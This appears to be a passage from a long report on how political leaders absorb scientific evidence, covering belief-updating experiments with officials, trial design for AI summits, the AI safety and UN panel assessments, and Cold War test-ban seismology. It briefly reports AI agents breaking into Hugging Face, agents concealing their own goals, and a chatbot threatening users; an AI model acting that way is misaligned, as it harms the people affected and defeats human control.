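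The mayors had good reasons to come. Brazil's local governments were short of money, mayors had told the researchers beforehand that they wanted more tax revenue, and the invitation promised to help them raise it. Politicians are less interested in some other kinds of information. *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (Kalla 2018) found that most American state legislators in an experiment did not care about learning what the public thought, even though they needed its votes. A session on how a small country could protect its banks from AI agents might draw more leaders than one on the general dangers of AI.

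### Paying for evidence and weighing it

Hjort and colleagues ran a separate experiment on belief updating at 14 of the confederation's meetings in 2017 and 2018. The 764 participants, about half of them mayors, worked privately on tablets. Each estimated how much an early childhood programme would improve children's cognitive skills in their own municipality. The tablet then showed them where researchers had run one study of such a programme and how many children took part, but not the result. To see the result, they could offer some of their tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average they offered tickets worth about $36, though that figure depends on assumptions about a ticket's value. The researchers let most participants see the result without giving up any tickets, so they could also observe people who wouldn't have given any up.

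On average, officials who saw a result moved their estimate about a third of the way towards it. About a quarter did not change their estimate. Officials responded about equally to good and bad news, and they did not favour results that confirmed their earlier views.

The mayors did less well with sample size, adjusting for it far too little. A study in Colombia had 1,420 participants, about eleven times as many as one in Jamaica, which had 130. If precision depends only on sample size, officials should have given the Colombian study about eleven times as much weight, relative to their earlier beliefs, as the Jamaican one. They gave it 1.8 times as much. For a large American study and a small one in Michigan, the ratio should have been 38 but was 5.4. The officials knew that bigger studies deserve more trust, and 59% of those who preferred them in a follow-up survey cited statistical precision.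 Hjort and colleagues couldn't tell whether the officials trusted the small studies too much, the large ones too little, or both.

The experiment took about half an hour, so it can't show whether the new beliefs lasted. Participants may also have moved their answers towards the study's findings because they thought the researchers wanted them to, though answering privately on a tablet should have reduced that pressure.

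### Good news and imprecise news

Vivalt and Coville measured how sure people were before they saw the evidence, which Hjort and colleagues did not. They recruited 400 people through World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops, at the banks' headquarters and by video call. Only 21% were policymakers, mostly programme officers, evaluation specialists and mid-level staff in ministries. The rest were aid-agency staff and researchers. None of these groups resembles a cabinet, but Vivalt and Coville argue that such officials often write the briefings that senior politicians read.

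Each participant assigned probabilities to a range of possible effects of an aid programme on school enrolment. The policymakers expected larger effects than the researchers and were more confident in their estimates, despite knowing less about the programmes. Vivalt and Coville then showed everyone invented results from two studies, including one that was two percentage points better or worse than the participant's own estimate. Some participants also saw a narrow confidence interval around each result, some saw a wide one, and some saw none.

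Good news had more influence than bad news. The odds that a participant moved more than halfway towards the results were about twice as high after good news. On average, k was 0.17 higher for good news, but when Vivalt and Coville kept only the values of k between 0 and 1, the gap fell to 0.08 and was no longer statistically significant. Only 55% of values were in that range. The rest came from participants who moved away from the results or past them, so some may have misread the exercise or followed a different rule.

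The evidence on imprecision is weaker. Participants seemed to make too little allowance for the width of a confidence interval, like the mayor who moves to 3 both times, but this was statistically significant in only one of three versions of the analysis. Vivalt and Coville estimated how both habits would affect someone who read six typical studies. That reader would expect an effect of 4.5 percentage points when the right answer was 4.1, which is a small mistake. Overconfidence looks like the bigger problem, because the range the reader was 95% sure contained the true effect would be 2.2 points wide when it should have been 3.2.

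Participants did better in another part of the experiment, where 308 of them divided a small amount of real funding between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the organisers would carry out one person's choice. When the evidence on cash transfers had wide confidence intervals, they gave cash transfers 8.4 percentage points less of the money and research 5.7 points more. This was a sensible response to weak evidence, and officials who are poor at adjusting probabilities may still know that uncertain findings call for more research before they spend a lot of money.

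People also came closer to the correct adjustment when they saw a study's sample size than when they saw the equivalent confidence interval, perhaps because "130 children" is easier to picture. Toma and Bell worked on another decision aid, which places programmes side by side. Vivalt and Coville list several approaches that have had some success in improving how officials update their beliefs, including decision aids like this one, training courses and group discussion.

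The mayors in Brazil showed no preference for good news, so the two studies disagree on this. Good news is also hard to define for AI risk. In both studies it meant a more effective programme, and few people object to children going to school. On climate change, whether good or bad news changes minds more seems to depend on what people already believe. According to an abstract in The Living Library's *How People Update Beliefs about Climate Change*, people who strongly believe that humans are warming the planet change their minds far more after unexpected bad news than after unexpected good news. People with weaker beliefs show the opposite pattern, so the same varied evidence can push the two groups further apart. If leaders treat AI risk the same way, hearing the same speakers at a summit could make worried leaders more worried and relaxed leaders more relaxed.

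### When the numbers offend a political belief

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by whether it suits what one already wants to believe. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017) tested Danish city councillors for it. They emailed all 2,445 councillors in November 2014, and 954 took part.

Some of the councillors saw figures on parents' satisfaction with two schools, which the researchers told them were fictitious. At one school, 107 parents were satisfied and 32 were not. At the other, 47 were satisfied and 9 were not. The second school did better, because 84% of its parents were satisfied compared with 77% at the first, but a councillor who only glances at the table will see more satisfied parents at the first. Other councillors saw similar figures for companies that maintain roads. When the two options were labelled only "A" and "B", between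 73% and 77% of councillors picked the better performer.

For other councillors, the researchers labelled one supplier public and the other private. Danish politicians have argued for years about whether private companies should provide public services, and the survey had already asked the councillors for their views. At the two extremes of opinion, an estimated 84% to 98% of councillors read the figures correctly when the figures supported their views, compared with 38% to 61% when the figures contradicted them. Random guessing would have given 50%. The effect was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons.

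Councillors probably stopped checking once they had an answer they liked. Someone who favours public schools and sees that the public school has 107 satisfied parents has no reason to work out what share of parents that is, but an opponent does. If so, the councillors were able to read the table but made the effort only when they disliked the first answer.

Baekgaard and colleagues expected more evidence to help. They gave all the councillors another table, comparing two providers of rehabilitation after surgery, with one, three or five rows that all favoured the same provider. When the private provider was better, the gap in correct answers between councillors at the two extremes of opinion grew from 28 percentage points with one row to 50 with five. With more rows, councillors who liked the correct answer chose it more often, while the others changed little. The researchers advise some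 caution because the pattern was not statistically significant when the public provider was better.

Councillors who know a lot about local schools might reasonably doubt that one fictitious table shows which school is better and answer from experience instead, which could explain part of this result. But they were asked to judge by the table alone, and experience can't easily explain why extra rows widened the gap. The councillors also could not answer "don't know", and they had nothing at stake. They might check the division if they were choosing a real contractor.

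*Motivated reasoning and policy information*, a follow-up by Christensen and Moynihan (2020), reports that politicians resist attempts to correct this bias more than the general public does. Two of the Danish researchers, Dahlmann and Petersen, write in *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs* that they expect evidence to affect political attitudes eventually, because few politicians can stay credible if they keep denying something unambiguous.

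The Danish results seem to contradict Lee's finding that American policymakers accepted evidence that was awkward for their party, but the tasks were different. Lee told policymakers what experts had found, while the Danish councillors had to work out the finding themselves, which made it easier for their preferences to affect their answers. In Brazil, Hjort and colleagues tried to provoke the same bias by telling some officials, truthfully, that left-wing governments had championed early childhood programmes. This did not significantly change how left-wing or right-wing officials responded to the research. However, only some of the participants took part in this test, and early childhood policy does not divide Brazilian politicians much.

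This suggests briefing leaders by stating the conclusion in words and then showing the data behind it. A speaker who shows METR's chart and leaves the audience to interpret it puts them in the same position as the participants in the Danish experiment.

### Briefings in American legislatures

Unlike the trials described so far, Adam Zelizer's dealt with a live vote. He told the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, that he had worked for a couple of years in a Southern state legislature for a caucus, a group of legislators with a shared interest. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and met about 75 legislators to deliver them. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018), he describes randomly choosing which legislators received research on which pending bills, so that he could see whether the research changed their positions.

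A legislator's position is a demanding measure of influence, because it is public and colleagues remember it. But it doesn't show whether the legislator understood the issue. Legislators also presumably knew that Zelizer worked for a caucus, so some may have wanted to please it.

Zelizer's most useful finding for summits may be that legislators' positions are linked, so that changing one person's mind can lead others who weren't briefed to do the same (Zelizer, 2019, *When one state legislator changes their position, expect others to follow*). One well-informed prime minister might bring several neighbouring governments along with her, and a trial that compared briefed with unbriefed leaders would then understate the briefing's effect. But a legislator who copies a trusted colleague hasn't learned anything about the bill, and if the colleague misunderstood the briefing, the mistake spreads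 just as easily.

Legislators also care who is talking. *Limits of Lobbying* describes four experiments in two states between 2016 and 2018, in which a nonpartisan member of the legislature's staff influenced legislators more than a passionate public advocate or professional lobbyists did. The experiments took place in four different legislative sessions, so the messenger may not have been the only difference. Still, the result suggests that when executives and campaigners do much of the talking at a summit, they might influence ministers less than an official from a national AI institute would.

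These experiments all tested single briefings or short campaigns. Crowley and colleagues (2021) studied longer relationships by matching researchers with congressional offices, which is closer to the lasting contacts that a summit might create.

### From reminder letters to frontier AI

The Brazilian result depended on a cheap policy. A mayor could start sending letters without a new law, and if they didn't work, she lost only the postage. Hjort and colleagues say that information may do less for policies that cost more, need more technical skill or provoke more opposition. A prime minister who leaves a briefing convinced that frontier AI needs licensing still has to find civil servants who can assess a model, get a bill through parliament, and persuade other countries to do something similar so that the companies don't move. She might learn as much as the mayors did and still have no licensing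 law two years later.

The mayors' session also rested on several randomised trials of reminder letters, including two in Latin America, so an instructor could give the mayors a number and researchers could later check whether they remembered it. No such trials exist for losing control of AI. Suppose a leader thinks the chance of disaster is 1% and Geoffrey Hinton tells her that it is 10% to 20%. She can't use the updating rule to decide how far to move, because it requires a standard error and nobody knows the standard error of Hinton's judgement. She would have the same problem if Yann LeCun then gave her a much lower estimate. After hearing Hinton, she might reasonably end up at 2% or at 10%, so researchers couldn't mark her answer right or wrong, as Hjort and colleagues could with the 12%.

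Schiff and Schiff (2023) sent US state legislators stories or expert information about AI. A trial like this can compare two kinds of message, but there is still no agreed figure for AI risk to compare with legislators' beliefs afterwards.

Political leaders' existing opinions could also distort how they read evidence about AI risk, as happened with private schools in Denmark. In Baekgaard's experiments, opinions about who should provide a service led councillors to misread simple figures. Leaders already hold strong views on regulation and on competition with China, and evidence about AI risk has implications for both. A leader who has promised to cut regulation has a reason to check the arithmetic of an alarming study more carefully than that of a reassuring one.

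The weaknesses found in these experiments seem more likely to apply to AI summits than the successes. Brazilian mayors gave too little weight to sample size, and a different group of officials may have made a similar mistake with confidence intervals. There is no obvious reason why presidents would do better, and the evidence on frontier AI is often more limited than a study of 130 children. A live demonstration of one model on one afternoon is close to a sample of one. A more encouraging finding, which probably also applies, is that many busy politicians will attend an optional session on research and remember some of it more than a year later if the subject affects something they already want.

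### Why no summit has had a trial like this

Imagine that the host of a summit with 28 national delegations, the number of countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, wanted to repeat the Brazilian trial. The host draws lots, briefs 14 leaders, leaves the other 14 without a briefing, and gives all 28 the same test of knowledge afterwards. The smallest difference that such a trial could reliably detect is approximately

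(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

standard deviations of the test scores, where n is the number of leaders in each group. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold. The 0.84 comes from wanting 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists.

With 14 leaders in each group, the smallest difference the trial could reliably detect is about 1.06 standard deviations. The average briefed leader would have to score higher than about 86% of the unbriefed ones, which would be a large effect for a forty-minute talk. A briefing could have a smaller but still useful effect, and the trial would probably miss it. With 100 people in each group, the detectable difference falls to about 0.40 standard deviations, so the average briefed person would need to score higher than only about 66% of the unbriefed ones.

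Effects on policy would be even harder to detect. If about a third of governments would adopt some safety measure anyway, a trial with 14 governments in each group could reliably detect an effect only if briefings raised that share to about 80%. Even if every leader in the briefed group attended, detecting an increase of 10 percentage points, like the one in Brazil, would take more than 300 governments in each group, and the United Nations has only 193 members.

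Also testing leaders before the briefing would help, because researchers could then allow for what each leader already knew. If scores before and after had a correlation of 0.7, the detectable difference with 28 leaders would fall from 1.06 standard deviations to about 0.76. The host could also test ministers and advisers, since there are more of them and they may be more willing to take a test. But people from the same delegation read the same papers and talk to each other, so 200 delegates from 28 countries provide less information than 200 unrelated people. If a fifth of the variation in scores came from differences between delegations, and the host randomly assigned whole delegations, the detectable difference would be about 0.6 standard deviations rather than 0.4.

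Diplomacy is at least as big an obstacle to running such an experiment at a summit. Hjort and colleagues could leave out half the mayors because few would miss the extra session. Excluding China or the United States by lottery from a briefing on catastrophic risk would cause a diplomatic incident, and the excluded leaders would soon hear from the others what the speaker had said.

A host could avoid part of this problem by briefing every delegation and drawing lots only for the order. Half the delegations would hear the scientists on the first morning and half that afternoon, with a short anonymous test at lunch. Or every delegation could hear both Hinton and LeCun, with lots deciding who spoke first. Under the updating rule, the order of two independent pieces of evidence doesn't affect the final estimate. If the delegations that heard Hinton last were consistently more worried afterwards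 than those that heard LeCun last, the leaders would have given too much weight to the latest speaker. The researchers could show this without knowing the true risk.

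## Scientific assessments written for governments

A scientific assessment is a written report in which a panel of experts sums up the state of knowledge for governments. It can reach every government at once, so a summit host doesn't have to choose whom to brief, and a minister who takes office two years later can still read it. Governments now have two assessments of AI: the International AI Safety Report, which leaders asked for at Bletchley, and the first report from a UN panel of scientists. Both contain far more about the risks than any summit declaration, but it is harder to show that leaders have learned more from them.

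### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio has chaired the report from the start. His team published an interim version in May 2024, a full edition in January 2025 and a second edition on 3 February 2026. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), planning for the second edition began in February 2025. More than 30 writers, many of them from universities and think tanks, drafted the text, and outside specialists commented on early versions. A combined draft then went to three groups of reviewers: advisers nominated by governments and international organisations, senior researchers, and people from companies and civil society. The writers decided which comments to accept.

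OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and China's nominee all reviewed the draft. As reviewers, they could object to passages, including those about the companies' own models, but couldn't remove them. The British government is more closely involved in the report than any other. According to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), it commissioned the report, and its AI Security Institute houses the secretariat. Nine of the fourteen secretariat staff work there, and the other five at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec where Bengio is scientific adviser.

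The contributors disagree about AI. The writers include Sayash Kapoor, who has argued alongside Arvind Narayanan that nobody can put a meaningful probability on disaster from human-level AI, and Stephen Casper, who thinks that calls for more evidence can become an excuse for delay. Narayanan and Geoffrey Hinton were senior advisers. A leader who reads the report therefore hears from a more divided group than the two guests who spoke to the EU's leaders in Dublin. But a text written by people who disagree this much can end up too cautious.

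### What changed in the 2026 edition

Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise from the most capable systems, and dropped the 2025 edition's coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. They expected the UN panel to deal with these broader subjects. They also added specific scenarios and forecasts, drawing on new research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, to show policymakers the range of possible outcomes.

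The report is 220 pages long, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, so most ministers will depend on a summary, and the summaries differ. In their list of key developments, Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. The press release from the International AI Safety Report (2026) mentions tasks that would take "multiple hours". Both can be true, since a system may manage a few long tasks but be reliable only on short ones. But a minister who saw only the press release would probably think AI was several times more capable than a colleague who had opened the report would think it was.

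The published list of nominating governments has 29 countries, including China, India, Brazil and Nigeria. The often-repeated figure of "more than 30" also counts the EU, the OECD and the UN. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, nominated an adviser for the 2025 edition but isn't on the 2026 list. Nominating an adviser commits a government to very little, and Bengio and colleagues state that the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it.

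An annual report also goes out of date quickly. Bengio's team published an interim update in October 2025 and argued in Transformer that a single yearly report couldn't keep up with the field. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every four to seven months, it would be two to five times as long nine months after the second edition.

### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. In February 2026, the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint 40 experts from 37 countries, with the United States and Paraguay against. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Members serve for three years and promise not to take instructions from any government.

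The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) prepared its preliminary report in only about three months. Its members first met in March 2026 and held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund contributed money or help in kind. Governments could not edit the text, but the General Assembly had barred the panel from covering military uses of AI, so political leaders need other sources on autonomous weapons.

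According to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), Ressa said that the panel included only findings with broad scientific consensus. This protects the report from critics, but leaders who need to weigh a dispute among experts may not find it there. The panel partly made up for this by listing subjects on which it couldn't draw confident conclusions, including AI's effect on jobs, how much AI could help someone make a biological weapon, and whether existing rules on AI work.

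A careful reader could learn a lot from its treatment of jobs. The panel reports that employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. It takes this as evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. That may be right, but the studies could also differ in their methods or in whom they counted, and a finance minister who noticed this would be exercising judgement in the sense used here.

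The panel's account of METR's research is less helpful. Its executive summary gives a doubling time of four to seven months and specifies that this applies to the length of software tasks, but it leaves out the 50% success rate.

The mandate also requires the panel to stay out of policy, and Bengio's team likewise makes no specific recommendations. The panel mostly complied, but it called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between governments, scientists and AI companies, and wrote that a global AI fund proposed by the UN secretary-general might help. Both ideas may be good, but Roger Pielke would probably ask why a panel with a UN secretariat put them in a scientific assessment.

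A minister who reads both assessments shouldn't count them as two independent opinions. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, two more members of the UN panel were senior advisers to his report, and the panel cites that report repeatedly.

### Ten weeks after the break-in

The panel can also publish short briefs on urgent subjects. It released its first on 21 September 2026, about ten weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, as presidents and prime ministers were arriving in New York for the General Assembly. The press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), calls the brief an "advance unedited version". The release also shows signs of haste, as it prints the same sentence twice in one quotation.

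The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The panel's first explanation for the break-in was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity, which is close to what Gebru and Bender argued that month. The panel was more concerned that training can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. It didn't predict a severe loss of control, but it warned against treating uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. The brief gave leaders both main interpretations of the incident, which most news coverage did not.

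The co-chairs were blunter than their texts. In the press release for the July report from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), Ressa said the risks "to our species" were too high. Bengio said science could not guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm. Science can't give such a guarantee for many other technologies either, and a leader still needs to know how likely the harm is.

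By September, Ressa and Bengio had both become more careful. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* reports that Ressa objected to a debate split between claims that everyone is going to die and claims that AI risk doesn't matter. Bengio separated what scientists know from what they can "plausibly" extrapolate, and added that people who shout loudly invite others to shout back. Joëlle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, said that investing in fear wasn't helpful. Her employer has an interest in keeping people calm about AI, but her point was much the same as Bengio's.

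### What governments gain by approving the text

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments much more power over what it publishes. Scientists write the full report and draft a short summary for policymakers. Delegates from the panel's 195 member governments then review the summary line by line, with the scientists present, until nobody objects. The scientists can reject changes that contradict the full report, but they usually can't keep a sentence that a government won't accept.

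| Assessment | Governments' power over the text | Usual schedule | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Their nominees comment, and the writers decide | Yearly, with updates | A summit may discuss it |
| UN panel on AI | None | Yearly, with briefs | The panel presents it at the UN's Global Dialogue |
| IPCC | They approve the summary line by line | Every five to seven years | Negotiators use it in UN climate talks |
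| Ozone panels | None over the scientific findings | At least every four years | Governments review the treaty's limits |

Governments find it harder to disown a scientific report's findings once they have approved them. In 2021 every member government, including the big oil exporters, accepted the IPCC's statement that human influence on warming was "unequivocal". Officials also have to learn the material to argue about it, as sherpas do when they negotiate a summit declaration. But approval does not guarantee later support. In December 2018 the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the UN climate talks "welcome" an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming, two months after governments had approved its summary.

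The main drawbacks are that the reports become less blunt and take years to produce. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation in the IPCC's 2014 report, complained that delegates had deleted almost three quarters of the summary's text on his subject. They objected to anything that might embarrass their own country in negotiations, and he suggested renaming the Summary for Policymakers the Summary *by* Policymakers. Delegates did not cut the full chapter, but few ministers would read it. An AI report on a seven-year schedule would be useless. At METR's slower estimate, the length of tasks AI can complete would double twelve times between editions, about a four-thousandfold increase.

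The experience of the ozone panels suggests that an assessment can influence governments' decisions without line-by-line approval. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, requires governments to review its limits at least every four years using reports from expert panels. Governments had first agreed only to halve their use of CFCs, the main chemicals. After the panels' first reports, governments agreed in 1990 to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996 for rich countries. They could tighten limits on chemicals already in the treaty without ratifying it again.

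This probably worked partly because the problem was easier. Scientists had measured a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, a few companies made most of the chemicals, and those companies were developing substitutes. One of the panels assessed the uses for which industry could adopt substitutes and how soon, so ministers learned what they could do as well as what was going wrong. The UN's AI panel can't yet tell leaders much about what they could do. It counted over 40 types of instrument for governing AI and found that they rarely include a measure of whether they work in practice.

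Still, the fixed review may be the more useful lesson for AI. Ministers have a reason to read an assessment, or at least have it explained to them, if they must decide something when it arrives. No government has to do anything when Bengio's report comes out. The next annual report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will go to the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. But that meeting can't tighten any limits because there is no treaty that sets them.

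### How readers interpret "very likely"

A minister who reads an entire summary may still misunderstand how sure the scientists are. The IPCC defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90%, "likely" as at least 66%, "unlikely" as at most 33% and "very unlikely" as at most 10%.

In 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues showed American volunteers sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probability words such as "very likely" conveyed. The volunteers' answers were too close to 50%. They took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the scientists intended, and "very unlikely" to mean a higher one. Their views on climate change also affected their answers. Whatever their politics, they did better when the sentence included the numerical range, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", than when they had to look it up in a separate table. Budescu and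 colleagues found the same pattern in 2014 across 24 countries and 17 languages.

Those readers were members of the public. Valentina Bosetti, Budescu and others published an experiment in 2017 that tested policymakers and negotiators at the 2015 Paris climate conference. Participants estimated how much the world would warm by 2100, saw a summary of climate models' forecasts, and estimated again. They gave the models less weight than their own earlier beliefs, but they moved their estimates further towards the models' forecasts when the summary showed each model's forecast as well as the overall range. European business students moved their estimates further than the policymakers did, and the format made no difference to them, so testing a chart on students may not show whether it works on negotiators.

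Writers on AI often have no probability to print, which is a harder problem than choosing where to print one. Bengio and colleagues call it "plausible" that AI progress will slow, continue or accelerate dramatically by 2030. The UN panel warns that the gap between AI's abilities and the means of managing its risks "may" lead to catastrophe. One reader could take "may" to mean 1% and another 40%. An invented percentage would be worse, but writers could give the range of estimates from a survey of experts and state that it is a survey. The forecasts in the 2026 edition are a step in that direction.

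The IPCC's summaries are also hard to read. Ralf Barkemeyer and colleagues compared summaries from 1990 to 2014 with press coverage of them, in a study published in 2016. The summaries were much less readable than newspaper and magazine articles and hadn't improved, while the coverage had become easier to read and more emotional. A common measure of this kind is the Flesch reading-ease score:

206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

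On the Flesch reading-ease scale, a text averaging 30 words per sentence and two syllables per word scores about 7, which is extremely difficult. A text averaging 15 words and one and a half syllables scores about 65, which is plain English. Line-by-line approval probably lowers the score, since each delegation can add a qualification but nobody has much reason to remove one. The score measures only how easy a text is to read, so "AI doubles every four months" gets about 66 even though it doesn't say what is doubling.

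### Signs that ministers used the AI reports

There is little public evidence that ministers read either AI assessment. Two ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 edition of Bengio's report. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, writes about trust, growth and cooperation but mentions no findings about risk. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, refers to tests of AI models, thresholds for dangerous abilities and gaps in the evidence, which are all in the report. He also writes that the report covers the concentration of power, but the 2026 edition has no separate section on that subject. The 2025 edition had one on market concentration, so whoever drafted the foreword may have worked from the older edition.

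At the launch of the UN panel's report, António Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). The UN sent the report to all 193 member states, but that doesn't mean anyone in those governments has read it. The UN published the executive summary in six languages but the full report only in English and French, so many ministers would need a translation to read past the summary.

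The September brief was better timed than any yearly report could be, and it got attention. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, Guterres endorsed it the same day. Also that day, 22 countries adopted the declaration led by Finland and Norway, which stated that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control". The declaration is weak evidence of the brief's influence, because governments must have agreed on most of the wording before the panel released the brief. Citations of the brief in the next version of such a text would be better evidence.

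Officials may get more from these assessments than ministers do. The UN panel reports that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, so a small ministry could save months by starting from a reliable summary. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* describes a later brief, which advises that countries can benefit from AI without building frontier models. That could help a minister in Barbados decide what not to buy. None of this shows that heads of government learn more from reports than from meetings. The reports contain better information than the declarations, but a prime minister who doesn't read them will learn that information only if someone raises it in a meeting.

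### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues wrote their report to help with the "evidence dilemma", which arises because AI changes faster than evidence about its risks arrives. A government that acts too early may get stuck with rules that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The UN panel uses the same phrase but puts more emphasis on the danger of waiting, warning in its executive summary that it might be too late to decide by the time the evidence exists.

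Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that high standards of proof can make the dilemma worse, first because the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing chatbot threatened some users in February 2023. Researchers also tend to study what they can easily measure, and many of them have worked for or taken money from the companies. A record of past safety may also be misleading, as it was for the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth.

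Casper and colleagues' second reason is historical. They print a 1965 statement by a doctor who opposed action on tobacco, a 1990 argument against climate policy and a 2024 letter against an AI bill, and invite readers to guess which is which, which is surprisingly difficult. But the comparison is weaker than it looks. By 1965 scientists had strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, and the industry was disputing it. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI will escape human control. People who ask for more evidence may have a financial motive, but they can still be right that it is missing.

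The case for waiting to regulate AI doesn't depend on trusting companies. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't act on speculative estimates when there are no past cases to check predictions against. The investor Martin Casado wants to know how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems before anyone writes new rules for it. Rules also cost money, and a bad one can be hard to repeal.

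The two sides disagree about how likely a disaster is while a government waits for more research. In a made-up example, a safety rule would cost an unrecoverable $1 billion and prevent $50 billion of damage if a disaster struck. The government could wait a year for research that has an even chance of showing that the rule is unnecessary. Waiting would save $500 million on average but cost $50 billion multiplied by the chance of a disaster during that year, so it makes sense only if that chance is below 1%. Two leaders who accept these figures should still make different decisions if one thinks the chance is 0.1% and the other thinks it is 5%.

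Casper and colleagues would question the even chance. If companies don't have to reveal what they know, a year of waiting may produce hardly any useful research, which would bring the expected saving close to zero. They therefore want governments to start with rules that produce evidence, and they list 15 goals for such rules. A duty to disclose costs less than a licensing system and is easier to undo, so it takes less evidence to justify. Some of their opponents might agree. Casper and colleagues criticise Rishi Bommasani and his co-authors for not disclosing five authors' links to industry, but Bommasani's group demanded a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policy.

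California's governor, Gavin Newsom, also asked a group of experts for advice after vetoing a bill on frontier AI on 29 September 2024. In vetoing it, he said that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Bommasani was one of the lead writers of the experts' report, published in June 2025. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a different law, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Legislators cited the experts' work in its text.

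## Earlier attempts to teach leaders about technical risk

Scientists explained technical risks to political leaders long before AI, including those of nuclear tests and missile defences during the Cold War and of climate change by the late 1980s. These cases are in some ways easier to judge than the AI summits, because governments have released many of the once-secret papers and we now know which of the experts' claims were right.

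### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

By the mid-1950s fallout from nuclear tests had alarmed people in many countries, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban. A country could avoid fallout by testing underground, but an underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, so the country might break a ban without anyone noticing. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that scientists from both sides of the Cold War study how to detect such tests. Their Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958.

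The experts had very little data. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, point out that only one contained underground nuclear test had taken place, an American explosion called Rainier with the force of 1,700 tons of TNT. The experts relied on one method to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the first wave should move the ground up at every distant station. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so the ground should move down first at some stations.

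Detecting smaller explosions required more stations. American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 to identify 90% of events of one kiloton and above, while the Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170, which he believed could identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to check the rest. Both sides agreed to recommend a system based on his plan. The next day, Eisenhower proposed negotiations on a test ban and offered to suspend American tests for a year once talks began.

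New data cast doubt on the agreement within months. In October 1958 the United States carried out eight more underground explosions in Nevada, two of which produced useful seismic records. The waves were only about 60% as strong as the scientists had expected from Rainier, and their first motion was harder to see. Penney's network now seemed able to identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more, four times the threshold the experts had agreed on.

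The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records how scientists explained this to senior American officials at the end of December. Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, presented the findings. James Fisk, who had led the American experts in Geneva, said the new data were more reliable than Rainier's but that further tests could raise or lower the estimates. He also explained that the network would still detect most of the same events, but that identifying them as explosions had become harder.

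Christian Herter, the acting secretary of state, then asked how airtight the system needed to be. A defence official replied that random inspections would protect the country fairly well. Only politicians could decide how many missed explosions were acceptable, even with scientists' estimates of how many a network would miss. Herter's question is better evidence of judgement than almost anything politicians have said in public after a briefing on AI.

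However, some of the revised estimates were badly wrong too. In 1959 Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was about zero. One cause of the error was the formula for converting a seismic magnitude, m, into the force of an explosion in kilotons, Y. The table shows how much the estimated force changed for a magnitude of 4.75, which the United States proposed in 1960 as the limit for underground tests.

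| Formula | Where and when | Explosion at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|---|
| m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y | Nevada, as Romney apparently calculated it around 1959 | 19 kilotons |
| m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | Nevada, as reported in 1981 | about 10 kilotons |
| m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | Main Soviet test site, as reported in 1992 | about 2.5 kilotons |

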